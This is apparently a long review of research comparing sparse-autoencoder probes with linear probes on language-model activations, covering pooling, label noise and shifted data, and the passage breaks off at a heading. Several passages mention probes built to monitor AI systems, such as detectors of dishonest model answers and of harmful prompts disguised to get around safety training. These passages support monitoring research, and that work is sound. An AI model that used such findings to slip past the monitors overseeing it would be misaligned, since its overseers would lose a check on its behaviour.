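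Kantamneni and Engels made this mistake at first. When they wrote their earlier post, *SAE Probing: What is it good for? Absolutely something!*, they were excited about wins on some very noisy datasets. They later found that validation scores couldn't reliably identify the tasks on which the SAE probe was better. They concluded that the wins were probably due to chance, and added a note to the post saying their results were now "substantially more negative".

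### Results with plenty of clean labels

With balanced classes and up to 1,024 training examples, an SAE probe scored best in validation on 14 of the 113 tasks. The average test AUC was slightly lower when SAE probes were among the candidates.

The quiver comparison can show only a small average difference because nothing changes on 99 of the 113 tasks. If the SAE probes chosen on the other 14 were each 0.02 worse than the baselines they replaced, the average would fall by only 0.0025. The average is useful for judging whether SAE probes are worth adding to the baseline methods, but it is a poor measure of how far they trail those methods.

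Kantamneni and colleagues list scores for 46 individual tasks, which give a better idea of the gap between logistic regression on the full last-token activation and probes on 128 SAE latents from the same token. The SAE used for these scores has an L0 of 408.

| Task | Full activation | SAE probe | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Are two sentences paraphrases? | 0.891 | 0.823 | −0.068 |
| Is a medical text about digestive diseases? | 0.618 | 0.563 | −0.055 |
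| Is a message hate speech? | 0.722 | 0.674 | −0.048 |
| Was a historical figure a politician? | 0.750 | 0.746 | −0.004 |
| Does the text contain "living room"? | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0 |
| Is a common-sense answer true? | 0.695 | 0.708 | +0.013 |
| Average of all 46 tasks | 0.934 | 0.919 | −0.015 |

Logistic regression scored higher than the SAE probe on 36 tasks and lower on one, and the two tied to three decimal places on nine. On average, the SAE probe ordered 8.1% of pairs wrongly and logistic regression 6.6%, so the SAE probe made about a fifth more errors. On the 14 tasks where logistic regression scored below 0.95, leaving more room for a difference, the average gap in score was 0.030.

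A sparser SAE with an L0 of 68 did worse, trailing by 0.026 on average over the same 46 tasks. This fits the pilot result that denser SAEs make better probes, and it is some evidence against the idea that sparsity helps a classifier. Still, a gap of 0.015 is a modest loss for reducing 3,584 inputs to 128, if someone has a use for interpreting those inputs.

The replication on Llama-3.1-8B used layer 16 and a single SAE with about 128,000 latents and an L0 of 55. SAE probes again gave no significant improvement, although they did clearly better on a few tasks, which hadn't happened with Gemma. Since SAEs with a high L0 worked better on Gemma, a denser SAE might have done better on Llama too.

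### Few, unbalanced and wrong labels

The harder conditions were the real test of the argument from overfitting.

| Condition | Range tested | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Few labels | 20 training-set sizes from 2 to 1,024 | Quiver with and without SAE probes |
| Unbalanced classes | 19 mixtures from 5% to 95% positive, in both training and test sets | Quiver with and without SAE probes |
| Wrong labels | 11 levels from 0 to 50% flipped in training, with a clean test set | Logistic regression against one SAE probe |

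SAE probes did not meaningfully improve average performance at any point in these ranges. Validation selected them for up to 40 tasks in some settings, particularly when the classes were very unbalanced, so they had opportunities to improve the average. Averaged over all tasks, the best SAE probe did worse than logistic regression in each of the three conditions. The Llama results were similar.

In the test with wrong labels, the validation labels were wrong too, so they couldn't be trusted to pick a method. The researchers instead used a fixed SAE probe, with 128 latents from the SAE that has about 16,000 latents. It had a higher test AUC than the baseline on many individual tasks, but it did worse as the noise increased. At 50% noise, the labels contain no information about the concept, so neither method can be expected to beat chance.

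These results would be expected if scarce and noisy labels harm the choice of latents as much as they harm the full probe. The study doesn't isolate this explanation, which would require choosing the latents with plenty of clean labels and then fitting the classifier with only a few.

Real labelling mistakes are rarely random, as one of the 113 datasets shows. CoLA consists of English sentences labelled as grammatical or not. Kantamneni and colleagues found a latent that seemed to be active on ungrammatical text and had an AUC of 0.76. Many of the sentences on which it disagreed with the labels did look ungrammatical, such as "He will can go". The researchers asked three language models to judge 1,000 sentences, and the majority judgement differed from 25% of the labels. Native speakers had disagreed with only 13% when CoLA's creators checked the labels, so some of the models' corrections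 are probably wrong.

The researchers then trained classifiers on the original labels and tested them against the models' labels. The single latent, a 128-latent probe and logistic regression on the full activation were about equally accurate. But on the sentences where the models' labels differed from the originals, the single latent did best and logistic regression did worst, by a considerable margin.

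This is weak evidence for SAEs because the subset contains only sentences with labels that the models rejected. A classifier that reproduced the original labels perfectly would score 0% on it, and a coin flip would score 50%, so a classifier can do well by learning less from its labels. Since overall accuracy was about equal, the latent must have made more mistakes on the correctly labeled sentences.

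### Was the comparison fair to SAEs?

The quiver gave SAE probes six extra chances to score well in validation. The validation set, a fifth of 1,024 examples, has about 205 texts. An AUC of 0.90 on that many texts has a standard error of about 0.02, which is larger than the typical gap between the methods. Some of the error cancels because every method is scored on the same texts, but the best of six SAE probes will sometimes get the top validation score by luck and then do worse on the test set. Kantamneni and colleagues acknowledge this disadvantage, but reply that a practitioner would face the same choice and that SAE probes also trail when test AUC is compared directly, without the quiver. The 46 individual scores support the second point.

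Selecting latents can make this problem worse. If a researcher ranks latents on all the labelled examples before setting some aside for validation, the SAE probes' validation scores will be too high because the ranking has already used the validation labels. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) avoids this in its probing test by selecting latents separately within each training fold.

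Another complaint is that the researchers broke ties in favor of SAE probes. Ties were common in very small samples, where most methods had a perfect validation AUC. The rule increased how often SAE probes were chosen, but it would lower the score of the quiver containing the chosen probe if that probe was worse than the baseline. At the smallest sample sizes, the rule made the comparison close to a direct one between the baseline and an SAE probe, usually the 128-latent probe from the narrowest SAE, because it preferred narrow SAEs and then large k. So the frequent choice of SAE probes in small samples is no evidence that they suit small samples.

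The researchers also used test scores to choose k and the SAEs, which they call a slight leakage. They defend this by saying they relied on trends across many datasets, much as they would to give a future user a rule of thumb. The leakage favours the SAE probes, so it can't explain why they did worse than the baselines. The choice of layer 20, however, favours the baselines, which performed best at that layer.

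The SAE probes may also have been weaker than necessary. Their performance generally kept rising up to k = 512, the largest value plotted, and they used only logistic regression, while the baselines used five methods. According to Tyagi and Heimersheim (2026), in *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, Kantamneni and colleagues also found that correcting for differences in scale between latents improves the selection of latents when k is below 32, which would affect the 16-latent probes. Kantamneni and colleagues accept that a better-tuned SAE probe might win, but they think researchers should then put the same effort into the baselines. In their experience, the apparent advantages disappeared when they did. For example, much of the benefit of pooling latents across tokens vanished against a baseline that could also use every token.

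### Would perfect latents win?

Demian Till raised a more basic objection in the discussion of Kantamneni and Engels' post. Even an SAE that recovered every feature the model represents at a layer, with no reconstruction error, might do worse than a probe on the full activations. The model may represent the concept clearly at some other layer. It may not represent the concept as a direction at any layer, and Till thinks this is likely when the concept is whether one half of a prompt logically entails the other. Or the concept may combine too many features for 16 or 128 latents to cover. In all of these cases, a full probe can still do reasonably well by combining many weak clues.

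If Till is right, the results provide little evidence about how useful SAEs are for tracing a model's computations. A respondent in the same discussion agrees that the results matter little to someone who only wants to discover features without labels, but still considers them bad news, because SAEs that capture the model's own concepts and miss the ones people care about are much less useful in practice. The respondent concedes that using one layer for every task somewhat favours probes on full activations, but doubts that this makes a big difference. Till suggests testing every method at a range of layers.

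The paper acknowledges that even the model's true features might help a classifier only slightly, and suggests testing this on small models whose features are known. *SynthSAEBench* (2026) comes close to that test, using artificial activations built from known features. Its logistic regression probes, trained on a sample of two million activations to detect the 4,096 most common features, had an average F1 of 0.974 and an average AUC of 0.9999. The best SAE reached an F1 of about 0.88.

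Every concept in this test is a true feature, so an SAE that had recovered them all would score 1. The shortfall must therefore come from the SAE's failure to recover the features, and Till's objection can't explain it. On real tasks such as entailment, both problems could be present. The artificial test also gave the probes a very large number of labels. Repeating it with ten labels per feature, and with the true features as a competitor, would directly measure how much a perfect dictionary could help.

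### Later tests on language models

Kantamneni and colleagues reduced positives and negatives together in their test with few labels, and their most unbalanced condition still had 5% positives. Someone monitoring a model for rare misbehaviour might have thousands of ordinary examples and only a handful of bad ones. Tyagi and Heimersheim studied this case by training spam detectors on Gemma-2-9B with 1,750 ordinary emails, and dishonesty detectors on Llama-3.3-70B with 340 honest answers. In both tasks, they varied the number of positive examples from one upwards.

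With one to ten positive examples in the training set, training the five best probes on all the negatives, instead of an equal number of each class, raised AUC by an average of 0.045 on spam and 0.055 on dishonesty. With 50 to 150 positives, the gain was 0.007 or less. When positives are few, collecting more negatives can therefore raise AUC by several times the typical difference between full and SAE probes.

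Tyagi and Heimersheim's SAE probes were not well suited to testing the argument from overfitting. The probes used 1,024 latents because earlier work had found that using more latents improves performance, but that work was not limited to a handful of positive examples. With so few positives, a probe on 1,024 latents can easily memorise the training set, much as a probe on the full activations can.

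One side result does favour SAE probes. When GPT-4o mini wrote extra spam emails modelled on the real ones, SAE probes kept improving even with 10 or 20 times the original number of positive examples. Linear probes levelled off, and a method that compares each activation with the average of each class got much worse. Repetitive synthetic emails may do less damage to a classifier trained on SAE latents. But the SAE probes also started from a lower score, so they had more room to improve.

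Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind also found that SAE probes did worse than ordinary linear probes, this time at detecting harmful intent in users' prompts. Their result covers a different task but isn't fully independent of the earlier one, since Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda worked on both projects.

Newer SAEs haven't clearly closed the gap with probes on full activations. In *Shaped SAEs* (2026), a new design beat existing SAEs on SAEBench's smaller probing test but was only marginally better on the 113 tasks. Those comparisons were with other SAEs, so they don't measure how far the new design still is from matching a full probe.

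Some studies report that SAE-based classifiers beat their baselines. Lamsiyah and colleagues argue that these results don't necessarily contradict the negative ones, because the studies differ in how they extract and combine activations, which latents they use, which classifier they fit and which baseline they compare it with. They caution against attributing the disagreement to any one of these differences.

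### Vision models

*Measuring Monosemanticity in Sparse Autoencoders via Latent Activation Coherence* (2026) compares linear probes on the raw features of three vision models (DINOv3, CLIP and BLIP) with linear probes on the latents of SAEs trained on those features. The probes sorted mini-ImageNet images into 100 classes.

Every probe for BLIP was more than 90% accurate at telling 100 kinds of object apart, as were 18 of the 19 for DINOv3. Random guessing would be 1% accurate. CLIP's probes were less accurate on both raw features and latents. SAEs can therefore preserve most of the information needed for this task, at least for BLIP and DINOv3. Raw features and latents could still differ by several points when both exceed 90%, which would be a large gap compared with the language results.

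The researchers ran this experiment to prepare for another one, on deleting concepts, and didn't tune the probes for each case. It tests whether the information survives in the SAE's latents taken together, but not whether using a short list of latents would require fewer labels, which is the advantage the argument for SAEs would lead us to expect.

Olson, Hinck and colleagues (2025) are more enthusiastic in *Probing the Representational Power of Sparse Autoencoders in Vision Models*, and see strong potential for SAEs to improve interpretability, generalisation and steering in vision. SAE latents could improve interpretability or steering without classifying images more accurately than the features they were computed from.

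## Pooling over tokens and the strength of the baseline

In most of their tests, Kantamneni and colleagues gave every classifier only the last token's activation. A text of 1,024 tokens has 1,023 other activations at the same layer, and a concept may show up most clearly in one of those. SAE probes had their largest apparent gain over ordinary probes when the SAE probes could use all the tokens, but more than half of that gain disappeared once the ordinary probes could too.

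### Four ways to pool

A classifier must produce one score per text, but a text of n tokens has n activations, x₁, x₂, …, xₙ.

Last-token pooling uses only xₙ. In models such as Gemma, each activation depends only on its own token and earlier ones, so the last activation is the only one that can reflect the whole text. But the model uses it mainly to predict what comes next, and it may carry little information about a detail from many sentences earlier.

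Mean pooling averages the activations. For a linear probe, it doesn't matter whether the averaging comes before or after the scoring:

w · (x₁ + … + xₙ)/n = (w · x₁ + … + w · xₙ)/n

*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) uses this as its simplest baseline. Averaging works well for properties that run through a whole text, such as its language, but it shrinks a signal on one token in 100 to a hundredth of its size.

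Max pooling takes the largest value of each coordinate or latent, wherever in the text it occurs. Different entries usually come from different tokens, so the model never computed the pooled vector itself. Tyagi and Heimersheim also tried a softer version that uses every value but gives larger ones more weight.

Attention pooling learns which tokens to use. The attention probe that Kantamneni and colleagues used has two trained vectors, q and v, each with as many entries as an activation:

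score = α₁(v · x₁) + … + αₙ(v · xₙ), where αₜ = exp(q · xₜ) / [exp(q · x₁) + … + exp(q · xₙ)]

The vector q determines how much weight each token gets, and v determines the value each token contributes to the weighted average. For example, if a text has three tokens with q · x equal to 0, 0 and 3, their weights are about 4.5%, 4.5% and 91%. With v · x equal to −1, 0 and 2, the text's score is 1.77, compared with 0.33 for a plain average. If q is zero, every token gets the same weight and the attention probe becomes a mean-pooled linear probe.

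EleutherAI's *Attention Probes* describes a version with several heads, each with its own q and v, and a learned adjustment for each token's position. It was usually more accurate than mean pooling with eight heads, but results were mixed with one. Kantamneni and colleagues' probe had one head and no position adjustment, so it was probably not the strongest baseline of this kind.

### Why the maximum suits latents

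A latent is zero on most tokens, so its maximum shows whether it was active anywhere in the text, and how strongly. If it has the value 5 on one token of a 100-token text and is zero on the others, its maximum is 5 and its mean is 0.05. Its value at the last token is zero unless the active token is the last.

A raw coordinate varies from token to token because many features contribute to it. Suppose its values are independent and normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, and the concept adds 1 to the value at a single token in 100. Without the concept, the largest of 100 such values would average about 2.5 above the mean. The token with the concept therefore has the largest value in only about 8% of texts, and in the rest the concept doesn't affect the maximum. If the concept lowers the coordinate instead, it is even less likely to affect the maximum.

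Max pooling also depends on the choice of axes. If the activations are rotated, a linear probe on the last token or the mean can compensate by changing its weights. With max pooling, the largest values along the new axes may come from different tokens, and new weights can't recover the discarded values. The residual stream's axes have no special status by design, so there is little reason to expect their maxima to be informative. Kantamneni and colleagues say that max-pooling raw coordinates works poorly, although the table they cite gives max-pooled scores only for SAE latents.

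Other experiments only partly support this argument. *Measuring Concept Content in Text from LLM Activations* (2026) compares pooling methods for raw activations on three tasks about environmental, social and governance content. Max pooling was best on two and last-token pooling on the third. *AbsTopK* (2025) reports that mean pooling was slightly better than max pooling for SAE latents across 35 tasks, such as identifying a text's language or topic. Such properties usually show throughout a text, which probably favors mean pooling.

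A probe can also do badly because it is trained and scored on different tokens. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) fitted directions to last-token activations and then scored each text by its highest-scoring token, as *AxBench* does. This was worse than scoring the last token in all six comparisons, by up to 0.10 in AUC for truthfulness. The paper didn't fit directions to all the tokens, so the loss may come from the mismatch and not from max pooling itself.

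### Anthropic's harmful-biology classifiers

*Using Dictionary Learning Features as Classifiers* (Bricken, Marcus and colleagues at Anthropic, 2024) tested pooled SAE latents on telling harmful prompts about bioweapons from harmless ones. It compared logistic regressions trained on SAE latents with ones trained on raw activations, both using the residual stream in the middle of two models, a small one with 18 layers and Claude 3 Sonnet. The training prompts were synthetic, and the test prompts came from several synthetic sets and one human-written set.

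In the small model, max-pooled latents did about as well as raw activations on the synthetic sets, or perhaps slightly better. In Sonnet, with an SAE of about a million latents, max-pooled latents did best on the synthetic sets. On the human-written set, last-token pooling beat max pooling in the small model, and raw activations were slightly ahead of latents in Sonnet.

This reversal matters because the human-written set is closer to the data a deployed classifier would receive. Max pooling gives the classifier about 100 times as many active latents per prompt as the last token does, and Bricken, Marcus and colleagues suggest that these extra latents may have let it overfit the synthetic prompts. They also found accidental patterns in the synthetic data that could have contributed. Max pooling improved the raw-activation classifier on synthetic data too, so at least part of the benefit came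 from using more tokens rather than from using latents.

Adding synthetic biology text to the SAE's training data also improved the latent classifier on every test set except the human-written one. This is an advantage for someone who has plenty of unlabelled text on the subject, but it means that the SAE classifier benefited from biology data that the raw-activation classifier didn't have.

The latents had a larger lead on prompts translated into languages such as Korean and Hebrew or encoded in formats such as base64. Their AUC was 0.96, against 0.90 for raw activations, so they put 4% of pairs in the wrong order instead of 10%. Kantamneni and Engels point out that this result comes from a single dataset and was reported without a margin of error. A later company study, Goodfire's *Deploying Interpretability to Production with Rakuten*, reports that SAE probes for finding personal information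 in text carried over from synthetic to real data much better than other probes.

Two smaller experiments in the Anthropic note help explain what the latents add. In the first, the researchers combined the latents with the SAE's residual, the part of the activation that its reconstruction misses. This closed the gap where latents had done worse than raw activations. A classifier on the residual alone also did about as well as one on latents or raw activations, so the residual seems to hold more than the information the latents lack. The researchers suspect that the sparsity penalty makes latent values too small, which leaves traces of every feature in the residual.

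The second experiment used decision trees instead of logistic regression. A decision tree classifies a prompt by testing one input at a time. Trees on latents beat trees on raw activations, though both did worse than logistic regression. A tree, like max pooling, depends on what individual axes represent, whereas logistic regression can combine all of them.

Bricken, Marcus and colleagues asked readers to treat their note like preliminary results shared at a lab meeting. They called raw activations "a strong baseline" that may be preferable when accuracy matters more than the particular benefits of latents. They noted that both of their pooling methods lose information, and suggested that attention pooling might improve both kinds of classifier.

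### Letting ordinary probes use every token

Kantamneni and colleagues tried attention pooling on a random sample of their datasets, using SAE probes with 128 latents. They measured how often the SAE probe beat the baseline.

| SAE probe uses | Baseline uses | SAE probe wins |
|---|---|---|
| Last token | Last token | 2.2% |
| Maximum over all tokens | Last token | 19.6% |
| Last token or maximum | Last token or attention | 8.7% |

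In the last row, each side used the kind of pooling that scored best on validation, as in the quiver procedure. The second row changes the number of tokens as well as the representation, and only for one side, so the first two rows alone do not show that SAEs are especially good at collecting information spread across a text.

The paper describes the sample as 60 datasets, but the percentages correspond to 1, 9 and 4 of the 46 datasets for which it lists scores. The listed test scores give the same three counts if a win means a lead of more than 0.005 in AUC. By that standard, the win rate in the third comparison is 8.7%, but the baselines lead on only 16 of the other 42 tasks, and the remaining 26 are too close to count for either side. The nine wins in the second comparison are not fully independent, since two are about news headlines and two are about emotions in tweets.

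Individual tasks show how the gain appears and disappears. The SAE in this table has an L0 of 408.

| Task | Full activation, last token | Full activation, attention | SAE, last token | SAE, mean | SAE, maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is a place in Manhattan? | 0.780 | 0.872 | 0.745 | 0.733 | 0.805 |
| Is a message hate speech? | 0.722 | 0.812 | 0.674 | 0.735 | 0.788 |
| Is an answer about everyday physics right? | 0.885 | 0.903 | 0.854 | 0.656 | 0.790 |
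| Is a medical text about digestive diseases? | 0.618 | 0.655 | 0.563 | 0.606 | 0.686 |
| Average of all 46 tasks | 0.934 | 0.940 | 0.919 | 0.876 | 0.924 |

On the Manhattan task, the SAE probe trails the last-token baseline by 0.035 without max pooling and leads it by 0.025 with max pooling, but the max-pooled probe still trails the attention probe by 0.067. The pattern is the same on the hate speech task. On the digestive diseases task, the max-pooled SAE probe beats both baselines, so pooled latents may have a real advantage on a few tasks.

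The averages change much less than the win rates. Max pooling raises the SAE probe's average by about 0.005, because it helps on some tasks and hurts on others, such as the physics questions. Attention pooling raises the average for full activations by about the same amount. The gap between the two averages is therefore about 0.015 when both methods use the last token and about 0.016 when both use every token.

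### Summed and binarised latents

Gallifant, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoder Features for Classifications and Transferability*, reported a more consistent advantage for SAEs. Their method has three steps:

1. Add up each latent's values over all the tokens of a text.
2. Replace the sum with 1 if it is greater than 1, and with 0 otherwise.
3. Fit a logistic regression to the whole list, which has between about 16,000 and 131,000 latents.

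The second step, binarising, lists the latents that were noticeably active in a text. The list is like a bag of words, with latents in place of words. Gallifant and colleagues tested this method on Gemma 2 models, with tasks such as detecting toxic comments and attempts to get around a model's safety training. The SAE classifiers scored above 0.8 on F1, the main metric.

Gallifant and colleagues' two main baselines were TF-IDF, which counts words and gives more weight to rare ones, and a linear probe on the last token's activation. The SAE classifier again used every token, while the activation probe used only one. EleutherAI later trained ordinary probes on the datasets listed in that study's code, using two small Gemma models, and found that mean pooling generally beat the last token, so the last-token baseline was probably weak on these tasks. On datasets from Gurnee and colleagues, the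 last token was generally better, so no single choice of pooling is a strong baseline on every dataset.

The advantage of latents also varied within Gallifant and colleagues' results. When they changed the amount of training data for detecting toxic comments in several languages, latents had an F1 of 0.85 to 0.90, and last-token activations had 0.80 to 0.85. But they also list 12 scores each for latents and activations on this task, covering two models, three layers, and both original and translated texts. Both sets of scores average 0.769.

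Kantamneni and colleagues tried to reproduce the benefit of binarising by repeating their pooling experiment with the same threshold of 1, but the SAE probes did worse than without binarising. The replication wasn't exact, because they took each latent's maximum where Gallifant and colleagues took the sum, and used 128 latents instead of the full list. A sum of many weak activations can pass the threshold even when no single activation does. Kantamneni and colleagues also scored the results by AUC, and binarising removes differences in activation strength that could help to rank texts. The experiment shows that binarising doesn't always help, but it doesn't test the full-width method.

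As Lamsiyah and colleagues point out, Kantamneni and colleagues also tested pooled latents, and the two studies differ in several ways besides pooling. Gallifant and colleagues suspect that the choice of tasks and the method of selecting latents both matter.

### A positive result and its reversal

In the first public write-up of Kantamneni and colleagues' project, posted after a two-week research sprint, Kantamneni and Engels reported results on over 60 datasets and concluded that SAE probes were "a useful addition to a practitioner's toolkit". Across datasets and training-set sizes, SAE probes beat the best of five baselines 27% of the time, rising to 35% with fewer than 34 training examples. When 30% of the labels were wrong, SAE probes beat logistic regression on at least 40% of datasets, and at higher noise levels they did so on more than 60%.

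These win rates overstate how well SAE probes did. The post noted that with few training examples, SAE probes won and lost by larger margins, so a higher win rate didn't mean higher average performance. As the share of wrong labels approaches 50%, neither method can learn much, so each should win about half the time by chance.

The researchers also used test scores to choose the SAE that beat the baselines most often. They chose the best of the five baselines on the test set too, so the bias didn't all favour SAEs.

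The later paper mostly used validation scores to choose between methods, and it reached the opposite conclusion. There was a similar but smaller reversal with pooling, which, according to Kantamneni and Engels, "seemed really promising" until they built the attention probe.

### A rule for fair comparisons

Both sides should get the same tokens, the same tuning effort and the same data for making choices. They don't need the same pooling method, and taking the maximum on both sides can handicap raw coordinates for the reasons given above. If the latents are pooled over the whole text, the activation probe should have at least mean pooling, attention pooling and the last token as options.

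The easiest way to compare tuning effort is to count the candidate probes. A researcher who tries three SAEs, two numbers of latents and three kinds of pooling has 18 SAE probes to choose from. The baseline should have a similar number of serious options, such as different penalties, numbers of attention heads and kinds of pooling.

All of these choices, including which latents to keep, should use only training and validation data. Lamsiyah and colleagues recommend finding the cause of a gain by varying factors such as the pooling method and the latent selection method while holding the model, layer, data split, number of labels and tuning budget fixed. A researcher who changes from last-token activations to max-pooled latents should therefore also report max-pooled activations and last-token latents, to separate the effect of the extra tokens from that of the SAE.

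## Performance on data unlike the training set

In most of the tests so far, the training and test texts came from the same collection, so a classifier can do well by relying on incidental patterns in that collection, such as text length. Many of those patterns disappear in shifted data, meaning texts that differ systematically from the training texts. A latent that represents the concept itself should still work on shifted data, while a probe that learned surface cues should fail. Shifted data therefore gives SAEs the fairest chance to beat probes on full activations.

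### What the argument assumes

Smith and colleagues expected a full probe, with its thousands of weights, to pick up many weak correlations that hold only in the training set. They expected a probe limited to a few latents to pick up only the most important concepts.

Suppose, for example, that positives in the training data average one standard deviation above negatives along a direction that represents the concept, and two along an unrelated direction that reflects a surface cue. If values along the two directions are independent and normally distributed, the best linear probe gives the cue twice as much weight as the concept. In the shifted data, only the difference along the concept direction remains.

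| Detector | AUC on ordinary test data | AUC on shifted data |
|---|---|---|
| Full probe | 0.94 | 0.62 |
| Unit that follows the concept | 0.76 | 0.76 |
| Unit that follows the cue | 0.92 | 0.50 |

The unit that follows the concept performs best on shifted data, although it does much worse than others on ordinary data. Selecting the unit with the highest training AUC would instead pick the one that follows the cue, which performs worst after the shift. An SAE can therefore contain the right latent and still fail on shifted data, because the usual selection rules use only the training texts.

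To support the argument, an SAE probe would have to score higher than a well-tuned full probe on several kinds of shifted data, without using any shifted examples to choose its latents. It wouldn't need to score higher on ordinary test data. A smaller drop in AUC would not be enough, since a detector that starts at 0.70 has less room to drop than one that starts at 0.95.

### Eight shifted datasets

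Kantamneni and colleagues used versions of eight of their 113 tasks in which the test data differed from the training data. Two came from an existing benchmark and were deliberately extreme versions of a grammaticality task and a logical entailment task. For three tasks that involved detecting phrases, such as "living room" and "social security", they changed the language of the texts. For three tasks about historical figures, they altered the form of the names or substituted cartoon characters.

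One study trained each classifier on the original data and tested it on 300 shifted examples. Validation scores from the original data couldn't show which method would work best on the shifted data, so the study compared logistic regression with one fixed kind of SAE probe. The SAE probes often did worse than logistic regression.

With 150 positives and 150 negatives, an AUC near 0.64 has a standard error of about 0.03, so small differences on individual tasks could be due to chance. The researchers chose an SAE with an L0 of 114 because descriptions of its latents were available. Denser SAEs had made better probes on ordinary data, so using one might have narrowed the gap.

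### The "living room" latent

One latent detected the phrase "living room" in English sentences with an AUC of 0.99. When Kantamneni and colleagues translated the sentences into French, the latent's AUC fell to 0.64. They also had GPT-4o translate the phrase into 15 languages and measured the latent's response to each version. The latent was most active on the English phrase and inactive on the French one.

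The latent's automatic description, "mentions of living rooms or parlors in houses or apartments", doesn't specify a language. The description and the AUC both look excellent in English, and a user couldn't tell from either that the latent misses the same concept in French. The latent may detect an English phrase well, but that is a narrower concept than its description suggests.

If the latent were inactive on every French text, its AUC would be exactly 0.5. Its AUC of 0.64 means it was active on some of them, and more often on positives. Something other than the bare French phrase must have activated it, perhaps the surrounding words.

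### Removing irrelevant latents

An SAE probe could fail on shifted data because it includes latents that follow accidental cues, or because even its relevant latents don't generalize. Kantamneni and colleagues tried to separate these explanations on three tasks where SAE probes had done badly. For each task, they took the eight latents whose average activations differed most between classes and had a language model describe them. OpenAI's o1 then ranked the descriptions by relevance, with instructions to put latents that looked spurious under the shift near the bottom. The researchers fitted probes to the top-ranked latent, the top two, and so on up to all eight.

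Pruning from eight latents to one raised the AUC on shifted data by 0.024 for "living room" and by 0.052 for entailment. The paper's main text also reports an increase of 0.077 for recognising politicians. This should almost certainly be a decrease, because the paper uses the result as evidence that the task needs all eight latents, and its appendix reports that pruning failed on this task.

The table shows the "living room" latents in o1's order, with their descriptions shortened.

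| Description | AUC in English | AUC in French |
|---|---|---|
| Living rooms or parlours | 1.00 | 0.64 |
| Indoor settings and times of day | 0.87 | 0.62 |
| Rooms and enclosed spaces | 0.69 | 0.47 |
| Parts of a house | 0.75 | 0.62 |
| Places and attractions, especially in travel | 0.67 | 0.45 |
| Numbers, dates and measurements | 0.75 | 0.54 |
| Technical terms in computing and engineering | 0.92 | 0.45 |
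| Laboratory materials and equipment | 0.73 | 0.65 |

The pruning was meant to catch latents like the one for technical terms, which had the second-highest AUC in English and the lowest in French. But o1 ranked the laboratory latent last, even though it did slightly better in French than the latent for living rooms. The rank correlation between o1's order and the French scores is only 0.17 with all eight latents, and 0.75 without the laboratory one. Kantamneni and colleagues suggest that the descriptions need improving or that the French test set has a spurious feature of its own.

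Pruning recovered 0.024 on a task where translation had lowered the best latent's score by about 0.35. The main problem was that the latent itself didn't generalize to the translated text.

### Harmful intent at Google DeepMind

Smith and colleagues chose their task because they thought it would suit SAEs. They trained probes on layer 20 of the instruction-tuned Gemma-2-9B to detect harmful intent in a user's prompt, regardless of the model's reply.

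The training prompts came from one collection of harmful requests and one of ordinary instructions. The shifted prompts came from different collections, including one of harmless requests that models often refuse by mistake. In both sets, the researchers disguised some harmful prompts with text designed to get around safety training, and made some alarming-looking prompts harmless by adding instructions. The shifted set used disguises and instructions that didn't appear in training. There were 4,046 training examples, 1,014 validation examples and 3,850 shifted examples.

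A linear probe on the full activation had an AUC of 1.0 on the training and validation sets and above 0.999 on the shifted set. The best single latent couldn't fit the training set. Probes with about 20 latents fitted it and did almost perfectly on new prompts of the same kind, but they were distinctly worse on the shifted set, which was the opposite of what the researchers had predicted.

They also trained linear probes on the SAE's reconstructions, which avoids choosing latents. The AUC of these probes was less than 0.002 below that of probes on the original activations on ordinary test data, but 0.048 below on shifted data. The reconstructions must therefore have lost information that mattered mainly after the shift.

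Because the full probe was already nearly perfect, the study had almost no room to show that SAEs help, though it could show that they fail. The researchers had also used SAE latents to clean the data. One of the latents that best separated the two training collections responded to question marks, which led the researchers to notice that only the harmless collection contained questions. They removed formatting differences before the final comparison, which probably helped the full probe too, since it could no longer learn those cues.

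Smith and colleagues suspect that the failure has a mixture of causes. Harmful intent may not be a simple combination of a few concepts, in which case even a perfect SAE wouldn't help. The SAE may have learned the relevant concepts badly or missed some of them. Or it may represent spurious cues just as well as real ones, as with the second unit in the example above. The loss in reconstruction supports the idea that the SAE missed something.

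The team gave fundamental SAE research lower priority for the time being but kept SAEs as a tool for exploring models and data. Neel Nanda, a co-author of the study, later stressed that this experiment was not the only reason. He also cited failed attempts to use SAEs for other tasks, known defects such as feature absorption, and the small number of convincing successes.

Sam Marks, a researcher who has used SAEs to remove unwanted cues from classifiers, objected that the experiment didn't test how well SAEs decompose activations. Even with a perfect SAE, he wouldn't necessarily expect a sparse probe to generalise better than a full one. He sees the experiment as a test of a general claim about classification, that classifiers generalise better when they depend on a few sensible concepts. Nanda replied that harmful intent is a concept people care about, so a large gap still counts against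 SAEs.

Marks thinks a fairer test would let people apply their understanding of the latents to decide which ones a classifier may use. He had used this approach to remove a gender cue from a classifier without labelled examples of gender, although a simple method that deletes gendered words later did well on the same task. The pruning experiment is a small version of the test he describes, with o1 choosing the latents instead of a person, and it produced two modest gains and one loss.

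### Recognising unanswerable questions

Full probes can also fail on shifted data. Heindrich, Torr and colleagues (2025) found this in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?* when they studied the concept of whether a question can be answered. A question can be unanswerable for very different reasons. A passage may lack the requested fact, an equation may contain an undefined variable, or the question may ask the age of someone who isn't famous.

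The researchers used 2,000 examples from SQuAD, a collection of passages and questions, to find single latents in Gemma Scope SAEs with about 131,000 latents. On new SQuAD questions, the best latents were about 80% accurate and linear probes about 90%. They then tested both on four other datasets without retraining.

In layer 31, several latents and the linear probe did well on equations. A few latents matched the probe on another set of passages and questions, and some did well on questions about celebrities, where the probe did badly. The latents did badly on yes-or-no questions. The ICML workshop abstract of *Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?* describes the latents' transfer as ranging from almost random to better than the probes'.

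Heindrich and colleagues also found good latents for equations, celebrities and yes-or-no questions in layer 20, but a search on SQuAD had not selected them. They conclude that the usual search can miss latents that would work on other datasets. This doesn't show that the SAE has one latent for answerability in general, because a latent that responds to famous names, for example, would do well on the celebrity questions and be useless for equations. Finding that latent would also require labelled celebrity questions, which would then no longer count as data unlike the training set.

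Adding latents raised accuracy on SQuAD but didn't beat the best single latent on other datasets. Training on the yes-or-no questions instead often made results on other datasets much worse. The study reports accuracy, which depends on a threshold set on the training data, so some of these failures may come from a misplaced threshold rather than a poor ranking of the examples.

### Content moderation at OpenAI

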